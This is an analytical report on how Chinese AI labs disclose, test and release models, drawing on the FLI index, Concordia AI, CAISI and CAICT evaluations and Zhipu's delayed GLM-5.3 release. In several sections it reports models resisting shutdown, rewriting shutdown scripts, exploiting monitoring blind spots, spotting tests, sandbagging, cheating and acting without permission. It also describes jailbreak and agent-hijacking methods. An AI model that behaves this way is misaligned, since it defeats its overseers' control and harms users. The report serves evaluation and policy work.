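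Once the model is in service, Alibaba checks whether a user's question matches one in a library of questions with approved answers. A common question about Taiwan, for example, could get an answer that staff had written in advance. If nothing matches, Alibaba screens both the question and the model's answer for harmful or forbidden content. It screens questions with an adapted version of Prompt Guard, a filter made by the American company Meta, and says its version wrongly blocks fewer questions than the original. It also uses Constitutional AI, in which a model follows written principles, in this case on safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance.

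Alibaba also sorts applications by risk, based on their industry, audience, ethical sensitivity and technical features, and gives the riskier ones more oversight. An application counts as high-risk if it could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or economic stability. The company suggested that licences for open models might need to restrict use more than ordinary open-source licences do, depending on what the model can do.

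Western developers use many of these methods too, and some of the tools are adapted from Western ones, but Alibaba uses them for a different purpose. Concordia AI found that the work mostly served compliance with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Alibaba has since become somewhat more open about misalignment. In its review of evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in ways their developers did not intend. The institute also described two layers of safety work, one by the Qwen team on the models and another by Alibaba's security team. But it gave Alibaba, like Zhipu and DeepSeek, an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release.

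### The disclosures compared

The table compares three of DeepSeek's documents with Concordia AI's summary of Alibaba's 2025 report. It does not cover the latest model reports from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance, which may disclose more.

| | DeepSeek R1 safety report (2025) | DeepSeek V4 model card (April 2026) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash report (September 2026) | Alibaba's safety report (April 2025) |
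|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None | None | Three cyber benchmarks, presented as achievements | No discussion of catastrophic risks |
| Tests for deception or misalignment | None | None | Examples of agents cheating, without rates | None mentioned in the summary |
| Jailbreak tests | 2,232 templates, with results | None | None listed | Automated attacks; no results in the summary |
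| Outside testing before release | None described | None described | None listed | Only internal red-teaming mentioned |
| Safeguards described | Keyword filter, then review by DeepSeek-V3 | Removal of personal information from training data | Restrictions on agents during training and testing | Approved answers, content screening, risk ratings |

### Missing or unpublished?

Companies may run safety tests without publishing them. In 2025, Chow reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. The R1 safety report does not measure either risk. The information came from one unnamed person, who did not make clear when the tests took place or which models they covered, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Chow also wrote that Chinese companies, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI,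 had not announced the results of such evaluations.

If the source is right, the gap in DeepSeek's disclosures is due to secrecy as well as neglect. Other companies also appear to have done safety work they haven't published. Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it could hardly have done without measuring it, and Zhipu finished a safety evaluation before it released the weights of GLM-5.3.

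An unpublished test can still make a model safer if the company acts on the result, but outsiders cannot judge whether the test was hard enough or whether the company ignored a bad result. Suppose DeepSeek found that a model could copy itself to another computer in one attempt out of ten, and did not publish the result. Outsiders could not tell whether it had fixed the problem, decided that the risk was acceptable, or released the model without discussing it.

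Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details of their safety tests, since a full account of a successful cyberattack could help criminals repeat it. That doesn't justify hiding that a test took place. Without publishing any attacks, a developer could name the model, the test date and the dangers it tested for, and say whether the results changed the release.

The Future of Life Institute bases its risk assessment grades on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, so a company that tests in secret and ignores the survey can receive the same F as one that does not test. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Zhipu's F is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of weak testing than theirs, because Zhipu could have described unpublished work in its answers.

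### Safety teams, budgets and incidents

The department that ByteDance reportedly created in August 2026 covers AI data as well as safety. According to TechNode, it ranks alongside Seed (ByteDance's AI model unit) and Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app). Its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023.

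The department's name includes both data and safety, but all the work that TechNode lists concerns data. Staff find it, generate it artificially, clean it, set standards for it and check its quality. This work could contribute to safety, for example if staff removed instructions for making weapons from the training data, but TechNode mentions no such project. Wang's background suggests some experience with harmful content, but not with testing models for dangerous abilities. These details don't show how many of the staff work on safety, or whether they can delay a release.

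The Future of Life Institute found some meaningful arrangements at Zhipu for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models the company uses internally. Limiting internal threats matters because Zhipu wants its models to help build their successors. But the institute found no clear governance structure and no channel for employees to report dangers. It also urged Alibaba to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.

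Neither DeepSeek's three documents nor TechNode's account of ByteDance gives a figure for safety spending or staff. Any published figure would need careful reading, because a company could count the people who screen chatbots for political content as safety staff.

In September 2025, TC260 gave incident reporting a basic official structure by issuing guidelines for classifying AI security incidents, grading their severity and responding to them. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, though they could later support a response to such risks. One incident category covers harmful and illegal content, including cases where an AI shares hacking techniques.

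DeepSeek's account of its misbehaving agents is the closest its own documents come to an incident report. It names some of the flaws the agents exploited and the damage they did. It gives no dates or numbers, and it leaves out whether any agent got out of its sandbox, which would matter most to someone worried about loss of control.

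## What do outside evaluators find?

Outside evaluators give Chinese companies very low grades when judging them by their published documents, mostly because the companies publish so little. Tests of the models themselves give more mixed results. Evaluators in China, the United States and Britain have found weak safeguards, but also signs that some models became harder to misuse between 2025 and 2026. They have found much less progress on loss of control.

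### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and scores on standard tests, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

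| Area | Anthropic | Meta | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.65) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F | F |
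| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |

Grading was harsh across the index, with no company scoring above a C+. The 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless because the scores come from letter grades chosen by a handful of people. Both companies score far below Anthropic, but the gap is much wider in some areas than in others.

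Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, an area that covers how models score on safety tests, how companies handle privacy and incidents, and whether they work with the military. Both companies got a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI and just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. Reviewers found Alibaba's test scores "stronger than expected" and thought the company had dealt properly with an incident in which its AI acted without permission. DeepSeek's models did much worse on the safety tests.

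The Chinese companies lost most of their marks where reviewers had to rely on documents. The institute's grading sheet shows why all three got an F for risk assessment. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model for help with weapons, and lists a test of whether the model could get dangerous DNA orders past a supplier's screening. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, the entries on biological, chemical and hacking risks read "Not Mentioned".

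According to the same sheet, Zhipu released the version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. It had published one hacking score for the model, 43.2% on CyberGym, which the institute did not accept as risk assessment. Much like DeepSeek with V4.1-Flash, Zhipu had measured a potentially dangerous ability without treating it as a danger.

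The companies got some credit on safety frameworks for the pledges they had signed, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba got a little more for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek's F is already partly out of date. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek published a risk management policy around the start of December. The policy describes how the company will assess threats from its models and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. At least one Chinese developer therefore now has a framework of its own.

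Companies that disclose little are hard to grade on governance. Zhipu and DeepSeek both got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at the two companies, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. Alibaba got a higher grade, a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault.

The phrase "complete passivity" comes from the institute's advice on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute told all three Chinese companies to do their own safety research, because it does not consider deferring entirely to the government a plan. Its summary of Chinese law supports this criticism. It found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers frontier risks, so a company could obey every binding national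 rule and still have no plan for a model that escapes its control. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the possible dangers of large models, but requires testing only for cyberattacks.

Companies outside China have similar failings. Meta, xAI and Mistral also got an F for existential safety, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

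Answering the survey for the Future of Life Institute's index did little for Zhipu's grade. The institute rated Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some safety research into its products, but gave it the same grade as Alibaba, which had not answered. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Zhipu and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D-. That edition also credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk.

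The lower grades do not prove that either company became less careful. The institute judges risk assessment on each company's current flagship model, so a grade can drop when a company releases a new model with less documentation than the old one. DeepSeek had published a long safety evaluation of R1 but nothing comparable for V4. The institute also added two indicators between the editions, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

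Some of the criteria suit Western companies better. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company reports to the G7 (a group of rich democracies that excludes China), has signed a European Union code of practice, and has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. To reduce bias, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Its panel also included Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who warned the Security Council about extinction.

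### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI tests the models instead of grading documents. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In each area, Concordia AI gives a model a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests or how honestly it behaves. It also reports a risk index meant to identify models that are both capable and poorly protected.

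One simple way to estimate risk from the two scores is to multiply the capability score by the fraction of safety points missing, which is 0.20 for a safety score of 80 out of 100. Concordia AI's own formula may weigh the scores differently.

| Imaginary model | Capability | Safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 40 | 80 | 40 × 0.20 = 8 |
| Second version | 80 | 80 | 80 × 0.20 = 16 |
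| Second version with better safeguards | 80 | 90 | 80 × 0.10 = 8 |

The second version refuses as reliably as the first, but its risk is twice as high because each failure gives a criminal more help. Its developer would have to halve the remaining safety gap to return to the old level of risk. So an index of this kind can rise even while safeguards improve.

Concordia AI also identifies the models with the riskiest combinations of capability and safety, which it calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the first report, most of these were reasoning models, which scored far higher than other models on capability and about the same on safety.

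That report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index on record had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The trends varied among Chinese models. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell in the three areas of misuse, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

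Protection varied widely between models in the tests behind the safety scores. On SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. On StrongReject, which used 31 kinds of jailbreak, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, so public weights do not explain the differences between companies.

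Concordia AI reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this if companies mainly train their models to refuse harmful requests, which does little to prevent loss of control.

The finding on loss of control is less certain than the finding on misuse because the danger is harder to test. One of the platform's tests, MASK, measures whether models are honest. In the first report, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, since a model that misstates what it can do or has done is harder to supervise. But a model that lies to please a user might still shut down when told to.

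In July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The largest rise in the first report had been 50%. The new version may have changed the tests or the scoring, which would make the indices hard to compare. Part of the increase is probably real, though. In April, two closed American models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had seen since it began testing. The platform covers both American and Chinese models, so the rise isn't evidence that Chinese labs in particular became more dangerous.

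Concordia AI also has closer ties to the companies than an ideal evaluator would. It wrote the Shanghai framework with a laboratory that trains models, and its staff worked with Zhipu's staff on guidance for open-weight models. These ties give it better access and more influence, but also a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

An October 2026 test of DeepSeek's latest model fits Concordia AI's account of uneven progress. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. During long tasks, however, the model could still switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit blind spots in the monitoring and obey instructions designed to deceive it. These are the abilities a model would need to escape control, but showing them in a test does not mean the model would use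 them unprompted.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to. Its published evaluations address different questions about different models, so they are not a consistent series.

| Published | Chinese model | Main comparison models | Result on safeguards |
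|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Very weak against jailbreaks and hijacking |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek models | None reported |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | None reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Mixed |
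| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Did not block hacking tasks |

In the first evaluation, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might open a message telling it to send the owner's password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

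The next two evaluations mainly tested ability, though CAISI also measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so it can look well controlled to a Chinese regulator and fairly open to an English-speaking customer. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a lag of about two months.

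CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the results on misuse depended heavily on how the tester asked. CAISI first gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and chose the most effective. Even with that jailbreak, the model refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

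CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and the model never refused, even though each task could run to 300 turns. GLM-5.2 seems better at recognising stated criminal intent than at recognising work a criminal would want done. Defenders also write such attacks to find flaws, so refusing every task would hinder them, but somebody who wants to misuse the model can easily avoid refusals by leaving out their purpose.

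GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether it was right, so the results don't show how much the answers would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2's best results were in resisting hijacking. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to design new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results are much better than CAISI's findings for DeepSeek ten months earlier, although the gap may reflect differences between the two companies rather than progress over time.

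SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both research and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This verdict is harsher than CAISI's, but the hacking findings may be compatible, since CAISI also got no refusals when it asked for the work without declaring a malicious purpose. The biology findings are harder to compare because the evaluators may have asked very different questions.

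*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, and they did not report on biology or hijacking.

CAISI tested the two countries' models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding any outside filter, but it tested the American models with the filters that their public versions have. The comparison is fair for somebody who downloads GLM-5.2, because any filter on Zhipu's own service would not come with the weights, but it could make Zhipu's public chatbot look less safe than it is. Filters can make a large difference. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, the company's filter stopped most jailbreaks.

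CAISI is also part of the government of the United States, China's main rival. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that American AI dominates. An agency in this position may choose tests that favor its own country's companies. Several of CAISI's tests are private, so Zhipu and DeepSeek cannot rerun them. CAISI counts agreement with Communist Party narratives as a fault, though a Chinese regulator could pass a model for the same answers.

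CAISI's figures are more trustworthy than the politics around them might suggest. When DeepSeek's staff tried jailbreaks on the original R1 without its filter, they got unsafe answers almost as often as CAISI did from R1-0528. CAISI fixed its list of capability tests before it saw DeepSeek V4's results, and it reproduced some of Zhipu's published scores to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly. It also reported what GLM-5.2 did well. The strongest reason to take its findings on misuse seriously is that a Chinese state-affiliated institute found similar weaknesses.

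### CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

CAICT, the research academy under China's industry ministry, tested 15 open coding models in 2025. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

*AI Safety in China #24* gives some of the results behind these ratings:

- When people without expert knowledge described the attack they wanted, the models gave them working code in 32.7% of attempts.
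- 9.5% of the models' outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- Models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.
- They resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

CAICT and CAISI ran different tests, so their percentages are not comparable, but both found that determined users could get past the safeguards of Chinese models. CAICT had little reason to exaggerate the faults of three of China's best-known developers.

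The public learns less from these tests than it could. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a hospital choosing a coding model cannot easily avoid the two rated high-risk. Companies that expect to do badly can also choose not to take part. CAICT works with the AIIA, the industry alliance, to recruit developers. For 2026, it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

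CAICT also evaluates content. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes before it answers and found sensitive material in 6% of cases. It called this a "new type of content security risk". A user might see a forbidden topic in the reasoning even if the final answer avoided it.

CAICT acknowledged in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, judging that the harm could be very severe but was unlikely in the near future, and recommended long-term monitoring. The report did not discuss biological or nuclear weapons. CAICT's tests support the American findings on hacking, but they cannot settle arguments about pathogens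 or loss of control.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for more of these dangers. AI45Lab, which publishes the laboratory's risk framework, lists tests for self-replication, fraud by groups of AI agents and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly so that people underestimate it. The laboratory has also found that a model can become dishonest on unrelated subjects after training on data in which only 1% to 5% of the examples are contaminated. This matters for companies such as Zhipu that want their AI to produce its successor's training data while people only spot-check it. People who check one example in a hundred could easily miss contamination on that scale.

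The laboratory's results on hacking show how quickly such tests can become outdated. In 2025 it helped create PACEbench, which tests whether models can attack networks of several computers with real defences. None of the seven models in the first trial got past defences such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant real-world threat. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network was weakly defended and nobody was trying to stop the attack.

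The laboratory develops its own models and also evaluates its competitors' models, so it could be tempted to rate its own too leniently or the others too harshly. The greater risk may be that it is too lenient with every developer. It helped to set the red lines it uses, and its 2025 finding that no model had crossed one was convenient for all developers, including itself. Its yellow ratings for persuasion show that it is willing to report some bad news. An outside group could test its judgement by applying the same red lines to the same models.

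### Weak safety, thin disclosure or Western criteria?

Disclosure explains much of the gap in the AI Safety Index, and Chinese developers publish few safety results. An article in China Economic Review (2026), *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model. Only nine had one by launch day, so people deciding then whether to use a new model almost never had a safety result to read. The count gives minor models the same weight as flagships, and companies may also have run private tests.

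Better disclosure would raise the companies' grades without making their models safer, so the weaknesses that CAISI and CAICT found would remain. Zhipu's F for risk assessment was also a poor guide to how well its model resists hijacking, because GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

Western criteria are a weaker explanation for the poor results. They probably lowered Chinese companies' marks for information sharing, and they may help to explain the low grades for existential safety, which CAICT gives little priority. But they cannot explain why Chinese evaluators also found that models write attack code for amateurs or could disable the software meant to shut them down. The index also gave Western companies poor grades, and it ranked the French company Mistral last.

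Neo Research, a research lab, found that Chinese models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This is a problem for all evaluators who run models, and it may get worse. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that the ability to recognise tests rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as another model that can do this.

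A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This matters little when CAISI measures whether a model will write an exploit, because a model that writes one in a test has already shown the weakness. It matters far more in tests for loss of control, where a reassuring result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

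## How do the labs weigh open release against misuse?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded. If Alibaba learned that criminals were using its closed Qwen4-Max model to write attack code, it could retrain the model, add a filter, close the criminals' accounts or take the model offline. Zhipu could do the same on its own service, but not for downloaded copies of its models.

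Copies of openly released models spread quickly. In late August 2026 Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at hacking. By 2 September people had downloaded it 94,403 times, according to *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology firm noze. Other developers had already compressed it to run on cheaper machines, and one set of these versions had been downloaded 74,544 times. All of these copies would still work if Zhipu deleted its page.

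Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the filters on a company's servers do not come with the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found in late November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

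Anyone who has a model's weights can also train away its refusals. DeepSeek's staff warned of this in *Nature*, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted it about GLM-5.2. A lab deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what someone could do with the model after removing every safeguard. It also has to guess what people will be able to do with the same weights in a year, when they have better tools to combine with them.

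### The case for openness

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, rejects the idea that restricting AI makes it safer. In an internal memo that Bloomberg reported on 12 July 2026, he wrote that frontier AI should stay widely accessible and not belong to a select few. According to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), he argues that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. The memo may be the "Touch High" letter that Tang had sent to his staff the day before.

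The best evidence for Tang's view comes from the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face that July. Hugging Face wanted AI to help investigate, but American frontier models declined because of their guardrails. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Filters can struggle to distinguish an investigator who asks how an attack worked from an attacker. If only a few companies control the strongest models, their filters determine which defenders get help. Serious attackers may still get around the filters, for example with jailbreaks or stolen accounts.

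DeepSeek similarly argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and allow defenders to run models on their own machines. A hospital looking for security holes in its network, for example, may not want to send a list of them to a foreign company. Open weights do help with inspection, since they let CAISI run GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Zhipu's other evidence is weaker. When it announced GLM-5.3, it published a register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Axios reports that more than 1,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical. Zhipu also offered to scan code for open-source maintainers. It wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield." This work shows that AI is useful to defenders, but Zhipu could have found the flaws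 and offered the scans without publishing any weights.

Tang's argument also leaves out the advantage attackers have after a defender finds a flaw. Somebody has to write a patch and everyone who uses the software has to install it, while the attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. The week Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, the security firm Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The argument is weaker still for biology, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in the days it can take a software company to ship a patch.

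Open release also helps these companies win customers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes Chinese models as cheaper than the closed American ones, and easier to customise and run on a customer's own machines. Being able to run a model locally matters to foreign businesses that would never send their data to a server in China. Developers who build on free weights may later pay for the hosted version, and Zhipu sells subscriptions to its coding service for $18 to $168 a month.

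It is unclear whether open release earns the companies enough money. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that they had many strategies for turning adoption into revenue, but that it was uncertain whether these would work in the long term. In August 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence described Zhipu as on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". A company in that position can hardly afford to give up open release, which brings it users. Tang may be right about security, but he had a strong financial incentive to reach the conclusion he did.

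Government support for open release is not guaranteed either. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source, but in his next point he asked for security and controllability. Webster reads this as a demand for both, with no decision yet on how to balance them.

### The GLM-5.3 release

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Customers could use the model through Zhipu's services, but the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Only selected security partners would get access to the most sensitive hacking features. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

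Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores behind the decision:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws and proving they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

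GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the American models at finding flaws but trailed them badly at exploiting them. The lead is too small to mean much because the CyberGym result comes from a single run. The change from GLM-5.2 is much more striking, since Zhipu more than doubled the score on ExploitBench and more than tripled the number of attacks on ExploitGym in about two months, without training a new base model.

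Zhipu adjusted the six hours in the ExploitGym figures for how fast each model produces text, so they are not clock time. noze also notes that Zhipu's list of the models it ran on this test leaves out the American ones, so the American models' results probably come from somewhere else.

Zhipu wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It should have expected some improvement, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, rewarding it when it succeeded. Zhipu was surprised that the model also became so much better at turning flaws into working attacks. Tang presented the result as a strength, describing the model on X as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

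On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the announcement and warned that open models this capable would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact makes the warning wrong.

On 26 August Zhipu released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, without a similar pause. Flash had become popular under the name Ox Alpha before Zhipu confirmed it was the maker. The weights of the full GLM-5.3 followed on about 28 August, when the two weeks ended. (noze gives the date as 25 August, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still listed the full model's weights as forthcoming after Flash was out.) Zhipu acknowledged on X that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

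### What did the two weeks change?

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, with nearly the same text and one extra condition. A company that sells access to the model as a hosting service must first pass a Zhipu security review if the company and its affiliates have had revenue of more than $10 billion in any twelve months. Zhipu decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to a company that builds the model into a product for end users or only passes requests to another host.

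A review could do some good, because a large cloud company may give thousands of strangers access to the model. But the condition doesn't cover the people most likely to misuse the model. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines needs no review, and neither does a small hosting firm that asks its customers no questions. The condition also gives Zhipu some power over large cloud companies, which could otherwise sell the model without paying Zhipu anything. Zhipu had not announced the licence when it launched the model, so it may have added the condition because of what it learned during the pause, or it may have planned to include it from the start. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence.

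It is harder to tell whether the model itself changed. Zhipu said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests but allow legitimate defensive testing. The model card omits the safety test results, the security partners' findings, and whether the published weights differ from the model that customers were using on 14 August. One user complained on the *GLM-5.3* page at Hugging Face that Zhipu had "Safety Maxxed" the model "to oblivion", but most of the complaint was about hallucinations. Any safeguards in a server filter would not apply to downloaded copies, and a determined user can train out those built into the weights.

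The pause may have helped most by giving defenders a head start. The partners had two weeks to search for flaws with a tool that attackers could not yet download. That is short compared with the 90 days that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, normally gives a software maker to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

Neither the model card nor the launch coverage names the person or committee that decided on the delay, and there is no sign that Zhipu had set a threshold beforehand, although it had promised in Seoul to set them. Its behaviour in June suggests that it had none for hacking. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2's weights without a comparable pause, and two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that month that the model performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. The model card for the later release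 gives hacking scores only for the full model, so outsiders cannot check whether Flash was weak enough to release at once.

Before the tests were finished, Zhipu also announced how long the delay would last. A safety test can affect a release only if a bad result can stop it, and Zhipu did not say what result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private. It might have done either if the partners had found something alarming. Zhipu released the weights on schedule. Delaying a release for safety reasons was new in China, but the company had not shown that it was prepared to cancel one.

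### Did other labs follow?

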